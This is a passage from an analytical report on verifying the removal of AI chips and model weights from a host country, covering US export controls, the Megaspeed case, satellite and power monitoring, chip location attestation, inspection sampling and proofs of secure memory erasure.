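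The June 2025 check did not stop Megaspeed from buying chips either. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American media reports that the company bought more than $800 million worth for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If those reports are right, Nvidia's "no sell" list had not cut off Megaspeed's supply.

BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. It cited the risk of diversion, which is easier to establish than diversion itself. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the American inspections and has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. The inventory would help if it listed serial numbers that investigators could compare with Nvidia's sales records, though Megaspeed is paying for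 it.

### Taking away access and leaving the chips

In November 2026 the United States targeted the rental of computing power. BIS's new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

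The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips that serve such customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 16,000 units per chip. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale considers the limit notably low. An earlier Biden administration rule, which was never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

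A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it faces restrictions on the exports it can receive in future. The 90 days began on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule would take effect on publication in the government's official journal, scheduled for 19 November, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), written in December, confirms that date. The Korea Times, however, reported that the rule took effect as soon as BIS issued it, on 16 November.

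A data centre that complies by dropping its Chinese customers withdraws their access but keeps the chips, which it can rent to someone else the same day. The entire data centre remains as residual capability. The operator could restore a customer's access by creating a new account, which is much easier than returning bombs to an empty vault. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips don't move, so there may be no cargo to count at a port and no movement for a satellite to photograph. A customer that has finished training a model can also copy it and keep it after losing access to the chips.

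### Records of a departed customer

The rule relies heavily on records of ownership. An exporter must obtain and keep evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation, according to WilmerHale and Holland & Knight. An operator that keeps its customer list private may therefore be unable to buy chips. This applies the approach of the 2022 policy to companies.

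Ownership records can show that a customer list appears to include no prohibited customers. To show that a particular customer has left, a verifier would want the cancelled contract, the last invoice, and the system logs of which accounts ran work on which chips. The operator holds the logs and could alter them. Payment records are harder to fake because the customer's bank has a record too.

A verifier can also check what happened to the capacity the customer gave up. Suppose an operator says a Chinese company has stopped using 5,000 chips. If the chips are now idle, the site's electricity use should fall. If they are still busy, another customer is presumably paying for them, and the verifier can ask who it is. Electricity data alone would not help in the second case, because a chip draws about the same power whoever rents it.

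That new customer may be a front for the old one. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, so it extends to a customer from a permitted country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The data centre's operator may not know this. The limit applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of linked ones that work as a unit. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites would apparently stay below the limit at each. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because chips at unconnected sites are much less useful for training one large model.

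Operators may also dispute BIS's right to ask. WilmerHale doubts that the agency has legal authority for all of the rule, because BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to extend those regulations, which passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company already covered chips abroad that such a company rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies in the region.

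### Malaysia and Singapore as hosts

Malaysia and Singapore have not publicly objected to American inspections, but they do object, on grounds of sovereignty, to enforcing American law. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to evade those controls, and was working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". The European hosts of American missiles had limited their role under the INF Treaty in much the same way.

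Singapore's own investigations rely on its fraud and customs laws. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, police raided 22 locations and charged three men in a separate case about servers sent to Malaysia. By July 2026, four companies also faced charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Prosecutors accuse the defendants of lying to suppliers such as Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers. Because such charges depend on what the buyer told the supplier, prosecutors may not have to trace the chips to their final destination.

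Singapore has struggled to trace exported chips. Its home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the government had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. In the Megaspeed case, the police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. They returned her passport and she left the same day. Singapore later warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

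Singapore says it did not get enough help from the American side. Super Micro gave Singapore's police only limited cooperation, and in July 2025 Singaporean officials asked the US authorities to intervene. Wong said the US government had not supplied everything Singapore asked for. This reverses most of the earlier cases, in which the verifier complained that the host was withholding information. The Americans may have had a good reason to hold material back, since they were conducting a criminal investigation, but as a result each government had only part of the records.

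Malaysia had a different gap. Since July 2025 it has required a trade ministry permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Importing them requires no permit, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The permit system could therefore record what left lawfully, but not how many chips should still be in Malaysia. In November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether chips brought into the country had left again.

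The Vanguard USA reported that month that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The import figures would supply the missing records, and power use would give a rough check on them. Ten thousand H100s running at full load draw about seven megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. An operator that declared that many chips but used only two megawatts would need to explain the difference, although the chips might only be idle for lack of customers.

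Ministry officials had visited data centres used by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, as part of routine monitoring of the industry. The ministry clarified in November that these visits did not mean it had cleared either company.

The United States has put more pressure on host states. Its November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Commerce Department said it could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion.

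Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the new licences if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Each report lists the parties to the sale, the destination, the product and the quantity. Together with licence applications for other buyers, these reports could give the United States a running baseline for each country. Because the data would come from suppliers, the baseline would be partly independent of the host. But it would start in November 2026, after the chips that investigators are looking for had arrived.

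### Approved buyers and tracked chips

The United Arab Emirates has received much easier terms. In July 2026, under a framework the two governments had signed in May 2025, the United States approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The announcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), cites the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and its promise to match its own spending with investment in American AI infrastructure, but does not mention inspections. The November rule introduced a licence requirement for the UAE but exempted transactions involving only approved entities.

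The main safeguard is therefore the choice of recipient. That may be reasonable for a few large, closely watched companies that want to keep buying. But the risk of smuggling alone does not easily explain why Malaysia and the UAE are treated differently, since CNA reported in 2025 that an American inquiry had tracked organised chip smuggling from both. BIS justified the UAE's improved trade status partly by its military partnership with the United States. Patton and Podvig's description of verification as a political process applies here too.

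The United States has moved one check on chips bound for China to its own territory. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance and security before export. The test does not require Beijing's permission, but it cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

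The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, for example by attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message about itself. In mid-November 2026, senators were still considering proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to The Korea Times.

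## Checking the removal of AI chips from a host state: proposals and a worked case

Researchers have suggested dozens of ways to verify an international agreement on AI, but nearly all assume that the chips stay where they are, and hardly anyone discusses taking them out of a country. In a typical proposal, states declare their data centres and a verifier checks that nobody uses the chips for something forbidden, such as training a model above an agreed size.

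The closest thing to removal is consolidation, in which states gather their chips into a few monitored sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site, so owners would have to clear every other large cluster in the world.

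*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early list of ten methods, grouped by the access they need. Some need no permission from the suspected state, some need its consent, and some need special features in the chips. The same grouping suits a contested withdrawal, because the methods that can still be used depend on what the host refuses.

### What a verifier can learn without permission

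Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from above. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI finds them in satellite images by their outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. It counts and measures the cooling units' fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses this to estimate the site's power and likely number of chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%).

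About four in five of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 20,000 chips, that range is roughly 14,000 to 28,000 chips, even if converting power to chips added no error. This is accurate enough to notice an undeclared site of that size, but far too coarse to check a declaration.

Thermal images can show whether a site is running. In December 2025 SatVu, a company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution (SatVu, 2025). According to Lagonsin (2026), it shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. If those went cold after a withdrawal, the verifier would know that the data centre had stopped running, but not whether the chips had been removed or only switched off.

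Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 H100s, or about one megawatt, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

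The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one image classifier that found every site above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. The word "reliably" may also be too strong, since Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

Electricity records would help, because AI chips tend to draw power steadily day and night. Wasil and colleagues classify energy monitoring as a method that needs no permission, since a state could obtain grid data by espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the electricity company has to cooperate, which is the safer assumption in a contested withdrawal because the company answers to the host. Even with the records, a one-megawatt load would not stand out, because somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 data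 centres worldwide are at least that large, and telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also run around the clock.

Customs and financial records are more useful for verifying a withdrawal because they help establish the baseline. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need, which is how American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's work tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million (5% of the total) unaccounted for.

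People who work with the chips may know things that the records omit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and need little new technology. The other three use features in the chips or devices attached to them, and most of that equipment still needs development. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

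How well the human layers would work depends on how many people the cheating requires and how loyal they are. Hiding a new training programme might involve hundreds of engineers, whereas keeping back a thousand chips during a removal might take a warehouse manager, a few technicians and some drivers. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards for informants, modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Such a scheme could run without the host's consent, although a determined government could stop its workers from contacting anyone.

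### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

If inspectors have access, their work is mostly counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech system that states could set up with existing equipment. Each state reports where its AI chips are and keeps a registry of their owners. Inspectors visit the declared sites, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras. Guards and cameras then monitor the exits for chips leaving.

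Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so a verifier can follow new ones from the factory onward, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres, and most of them probably hold no AI chips. They also warn that lost or stolen AI chips would be hard to find, because from a distance they look like any other computers. Both points matter more in a removal, because the chips have to leave while the building stays.

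*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the inspections in more detail. It focuses on methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to check compliance with its export controls. If inspectors cannot visit, company staff could carry a live video camera through the halls while an auditor tells them where to go and which rack to open. The auditor can also make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code, to make it harder to substitute an AI-generated video. This improves on the sealed cameras that the OPCW sent to Aleppo, because the auditor can react to what they see. But a host that refuses entry to its halls may refuse live video for the same reasons.

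Avellar and Grunewald's most useful idea for a contested withdrawal is the random return request. The verifier picks chips from a list of serial numbers, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They argue this would be a small burden. In one study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, technicians already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

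A verifier could use return requests before a removal to check that the listed chips were still in the country, since nobody has to enter the halls. Once the chips had left, it could make the same requests in the destination country. A chip that reached an inspector there within a day would be very unlikely to have come from the old host. Neither check would reveal anything about chips that were never on the list.

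### A timed reply from the chip

The third group of methods relies on attestation. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because its signals can be faked and, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne found that timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message was more promising.

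The manufacturer first gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time gives an upper limit on the distance:

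distance ≤ signal speed × (total time − processing time) / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most about 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies over fibre in 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. This limit defines a circle around each landmark, and with several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

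*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this on a cloud machine. The timings ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations, and the true location passed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual precision as roughly country-level, although a landmark close to the chip can make it much more precise.

Unavoidable delays limit how precisely a verifier can locate a chip. The verifier has to accept the slowest honest reply, and *5G CATS* (2026) points out that each millisecond of slack lets a cheat place the chip another 100 kilometres away. The paper proposes using the fast, consistent service in 5G mobile networks. In simulations, the delays varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply that had travelled through a 300-kilometre relay. This would distinguish a chip in Singapore from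 one in China, but not from one in the data centres just across the border in Malaysia.

Timing can prove only that a chip is near a landmark, because anyone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away. Confirming a removal therefore requires a landmark at the destination rather than in the old host state. If a chip replies within five milliseconds to a landmark server 3,000 kilometres from the host's border, the chip has left. A chip that does not reply could be broken, switched off, still in the host state or on its way to the destination. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips cannot reply during shipping or storage.

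All of this depends on the key staying secret, and a well-resourced party with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat its protections. In a contested withdrawal, the suspected party usually holds the chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, from March 2026, still describes current chips as inadequately secure against such an opponent.

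Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to identify chips without using the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and a suitable program can reveal them. As with the radio-wave seal for closed rooms, the verifier records the responses to many random challenges in advance and checks one of them later. Here, the verifier records them before the chips go on sale. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the researchers identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs.

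However, each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by only a tenth of a percent, the uncertainty would be about three milliseconds in timing, or 300 kilometres in distance. Tee and Happel recognise that inconsistent timing could hide a move, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport.

Companies are starting to use simpler forms of location checking. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements in the Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies as proof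 of location.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those in use. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

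### Removing 20,000 chips

Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s in a host state and agrees to remove them all. The host bars inspectors from the data halls but allows them at the port. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the inspectors expect 2,500 servers. If each server has its own crate, they can easily count 2,500 crates, but the count doesn't confirm what is inside, just as American sailors in 1962 couldn't confirm what was under the canvas by counting long cylinders.

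Chip smugglers have allegedly already used dummies. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the allegations described by Avellar and Grunewald, the real servers were gone, and the conspirators prepared non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to show to inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspectors' visit.

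Inspectors at the port should therefore open some crates, switch the servers on, and have the chips sign a challenge. Testing all 20,000 would be slow, so they take a random sample. If 200 of the chips are dummies, each test has a 1% chance of picking one, and the chance that 300 tests miss them all is:

(1 − 200/20,000)³⁰⁰ = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The owner would thus have about a 5% chance of getting away with it. Smaller frauds are harder to catch:

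| Dummies among 20,000 chips | Chance that 300 tests miss them all | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 300 |
| 100 | 22% | 590 |
| 50 | 47% | 1,160 |
| 20 | 74% | 2,780 |

The chance of missing the dummies also depends on how the inspectors choose the 300 chips. Opening 38 servers and testing all eight chips in each would be convenient, but if the 200 dummies sat together in 25 fake servers, the inspectors would miss all of them about 68% of the time. Testing one chip from each of 300 servers brings that figure back to about 4%.

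The destination is a better place for a full test, because the owner will presumably install the chips there and switch them on. Each of the 20,000 chips could then sign a challenge from a nearby landmark, and the verifier could compare all the identities with the list. This works only if the destination state cooperates, and the doubts about the keys remain. If the verifier also tested some chips at the port, it would learn of a problem while it could still stop the shipment.

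None of these tests would find chips that the owner kept off the list. Suppose trade records show that the host imported 20,000 chips, but the figure could be wrong by 5% in either direction. The true number could then be as high as 21,000. Even if inspectors tested every crated chip and found 20,000 genuine H100s, up to 1,000 could still be in the country.

An error of 5% is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten expect about that share of the world's AI chips to remain untraced. American export records show how many chips suppliers have shipped to a buyer, but not how many the buyer still has. Chips also pass through resellers, some of whom keep poor records or have reason to lie. The monthly reports required under the November 2026 American rule should make later baselines more accurate.

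Broken chips add to the uncertainty. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, technicians would have removed about 270 of the 20,000 chips over three years. The owner would have to account for these, and could hide a few hundred working chips by claiming that they had failed and been scrapped. Leaked uranium in Iran poses a similar problem, but broken chips are easier to account for because the owner can keep them and the manufacturer may have records of warranty claims. An agreement should require the owner to hand over broken chips along with the working ones.

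### What 1,000 chips could do

Whether 1,000 missing chips matter depends on what someone could do with them. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. Real training runs get only part of that, perhaps 40%. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so 1,000 chips could perform:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is close to the compute used to train some well-known models. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August. According to Epoch AI, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. At the same 40% utilization, the 1,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations in 90 days, more than either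 model needed.

The 1,000 chips would still fall far short of what the largest current training runs require. The largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 80 times what 1,000 chips could do in 90 days at 16-bit precision, so they would need about 20 years to match such a run.

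All 20,000 chips in the example would also amount to about a tenth of the computing power at one American site, which Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates is equivalent to 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest training run in late 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s.

A baseline with a 5% error may therefore be enough if the verifier only wants to stop the host from training frontier models, because the removal would still have cut the country's computing power from these chips by at least 95%. A stricter agreement would need far better records. The MIRI draft prohibits new training above 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 H100s would pass that limit in about a month. To show that no more than 16 of 20,000 chips were left, the verifier would need to know the original number to within 0.08%.

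Better training methods steadily increase what developers can achieve with the same number of operations, so leftover chips that seem harmless when the ships leave may be less so three years later. The chips could also run existing models.

### Looking for the rest

After the withdrawal, satellites would probably show that the old data centre was dark and cold. With 20,000 H100s it would have drawn about 20 megawatts, so the change should be obvious. Later images could show whether anyone had restarted it or was installing new cooling equipment. A dark, cold building is good evidence that the site is not in use, and repeated passes would make a secret return to it difficult.

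The missing 1,000 chips could be elsewhere. They would fill 125 servers, which would fit in a couple of lorries and could run in an ordinary building with a one-megawatt supply. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that 1,000 chips remain, and a satellite search has a 10% chance of spotting the building. By the formula for an empty search, finding nothing would lower the probability that the chips remain only to about 18%.

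Splitting the chips between sites would make detection harder still. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. A verifier would then have to consider small sites as well as large ones. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but a removal agreement probably needs to be based on it too, since each of ten groups of 100 chips would fit in a container.

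The verifier would do better to improve the baseline. Sales records from Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors could reduce the 5% error, and investigators could compare them with bank payments and customs entries. An error of 1% would leave at most 200 chips unexplained. Most of these records are outside the host state, so investigators could check them despite its refusal to open the halls. An insider who could name the building would be more useful than all of these records.

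### Inspections that start automatically

If the verifier finds something suspicious, somebody has to ask for an inspection. Some arms control treaties allow challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. Accusing such a state hurts the accuser diplomatically even if the suspicion is correct.

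A proposal published by Uppsala University would allow inspections to begin without an accusation. A new international organisation would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and some anomalies would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would receive routine visits.

The proposal draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties carried out inspections themselves 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body in 47% of cases, and such bodies relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures support continuous monitoring by an organisation, but they are weaker evidence for automatic triggers because they show how states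 arranged inspections, not whether a trigger would have worked.

The triggers could work well at the old data centre. The parties might agree that inspectors will visit if its electricity use exceeds half a megawatt, or if a chip on the departure list replies from the wrong country. Such events have few innocent explanations, and these would be easy to check.

Searching the rest of the country would produce many more false alarms. At Menzingen the participants could at least work out what had caused theirs. Suppose 2,000 sites in the host state draw a megawatt or more around the clock, and the monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would have to visit 20 innocent factories and telephone exchanges, while the software could miss what might be the only hidden data centre. After 20 pointless visits, the host would probably refuse the next.

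*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, addresses the same problem for equipment that could be added to existing data centres to record what the chips do. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error or a random fault. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, and the system will deter nobody if the owner can dismiss every mismatch as a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the equipment for false alarms beforehand and agree on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. An automatic trigger for a removal would also need such a procedure.

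A trigger also cannot force a host to admit inspectors, though it can make a refusal harder to ignore. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define failure to cooperate as a violation, regardless of what inspectors might have found. US export rules already do something similar with their 60-day deadlines. But if the penalty depends on a vote, the patron can still protect its partner, as Russia and China can protect Iran in the Security Council. Automatic inspections would therefore achieve little unless the consequences also started automatically, and a great power would have to accept those consequences in advance.

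### Secrecy and sovereignty

Companies have good reason to worry about inspectors in a working data centre, because its computers may hold customers' data or a model worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues accept that badly designed verification could expose such secrets and concentrate power. They would limit verification to large collections of chips and use methods that protect confidential data. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables record the work, but the owner keeps the records. The verifier receives only hash codes, like those for the silos in Patton and Podvig's scheme, and later checks a random sample inside a secure facility.

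Verifying a removal takes much less information, because the verifier has to know how many chips there were and where they went, not what they computed. Serial numbers and purchase records reveal how much computing power a company has and whom it bought from, which competitors might want to know. But an international body could keep these records confidential, and the owner could take out any storage drives before the servers reach the port. A chip's reply need not reveal its exact location either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design that would let a device report only that it is in a permitted area.

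A host can therefore reasonably cite secrecy to refuse visits while the halls are running, but secrecy is a poor reason to refuse tests at the port. The objection also weakens once the chips have gone. The Soviet Union drew the same distinction between working and empty sites over its missile bases in Cuba. A host that had refused entry to its working halls could allow a visit to the empty ones, which would settle whether the chips were still there but switched off.

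Sovereignty is the more serious objection. To look for 1,000 hidden chips, a foreign body would want national electricity records and the right to enter almost any building with a large power supply, including military ones. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would help with declared data centres, but a host that is hiding chips has good reason to put them on a military base.

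Location tracking raises a similar concern. Nvidia's tool is meant to support audits by the US Commerce Department, so a host that accepts it lets another government locate some of its most valuable computers. Iran has argued that inspectors' findings could guide an attack, and that argument might one day apply to small data centres, which, unlike large ones, are not visible from space. Landmarks run by an international body would make the tracking easier to accept.

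Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis but warn that it may prevent verification before technical limits do. A host that refused a nationwide search during a removal could still allow tests at the port, release its import records and open the empty halls. If it refused those as well, it would be much harder to believe that it was only protecting its sovereignty.

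## Checking the removal of an AI model

A company can take its chips out of a host state and leave the model behind. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. It fits on a single drive, and a 10-gigabit link can carry it in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

When an owner sends its model weights home, the original file also stays in the host state, whereas Cuba had two fewer missiles after the *Bratsk* sailed with two on its deck. Counting departures therefore cannot prove removal, and the verifier has to show that no copy remains. The verifier also has no baseline count, because copies have no serial numbers and making another one does not deplete any stock.

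### Where the weights are

How much a verifier can show depends on who has held the weights. Verification is easiest when the weights never entered the host state. Users there reach the model over the network, and the owner can withdraw it by closing their accounts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A verifier could check such a claim against the owner's customer and payment records, and could try to connect from the host state. But a customer may return through a front company, as with rented chips. A customer that has been cut off also keeps every answer it received and can use them to train its own model.

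At the other extreme, the host has its own copy of the weights, or the owner has published them for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1. In either case, nobody can verify a withdrawal. The owner can take down the download page, but there could be thousands of copies, and a copy on an unplugged drive draws no power and gives off no heat.

Verification is most useful in the intermediate case, when the weights are in a data centre in the host state but on machines the owner controls. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, because the verifier has to know about all of them. They see more promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. If the owner has secured the weights this way from the start, the verifier knows where to check.

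### Filling the memory with random data

An inspector cannot tell by looking that a drive is empty, as they could with a vault. A proof of secure erasure solves this by showing that the machine's storage is full of other data, leaving no room for the model.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed the method for small devices such as wireless sensors. The verifier sends the machine enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so if the machine secretly keeps 100 bits of old data, it has no room for 100 of the new bits. It must guess them, and its chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10³⁰.

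Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the machine reply with a short code calculated from its whole memory. The code depends on a key that arrives as the last part of the random data, so the machine can't start the calculation until it has stored everything else. With an ordinary hash, a machine programmed to cheat could calculate the code as the data arrived and discard the data. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took 28.

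The verifier can also save time by asking for the contents of randomly chosen places. Suppose a server with 15 terabytes of storage secretly keeps the one-terabyte model. A fifteenth of the random data is then missing, and the chance that 100 questions all miss the gap is:

(14/15)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

If the same model were hidden in 500 terabytes of storage, the verifier would need about 1,500 questions for a 95% chance of finding the gap.

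The argument is sound, but it assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the machine has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the machine gets no outside help. A hidden extra drive would defeat the test. Perito and Tsudik accept that no software test of this kind can work against modified hardware, so someone has to open the machines and look, which the host may refuse to allow in a contested withdrawal.

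Outside help is easier to deal with. A second computer could store the random data and supply the answers while the first kept the model. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) proved in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that three newer versions of the method are secure even with such a helper, provided the connection to it is relatively slow. The verifier sets a time limit too short for the helper's answer to arrive.

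### Wiping an AI server

AI servers have far more memory than sensors do. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports early tests by Amodo Design, which is developing verification methods for AI data centres. Sending 500 terabytes of random data to a rack of servers would take two to three hours even over a fast link, so the machine uses a short random seed to generate the data that fills its memory. Each value is a hash of earlier values, so the machine would have to redo a long chain of calculations to recreate one it had deleted.

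The time limit makes recreating a missing value impractical. In the tests, the machine was assumed to have one millisecond to answer. Its main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A correct answer within the limit therefore means that the value was in memory.

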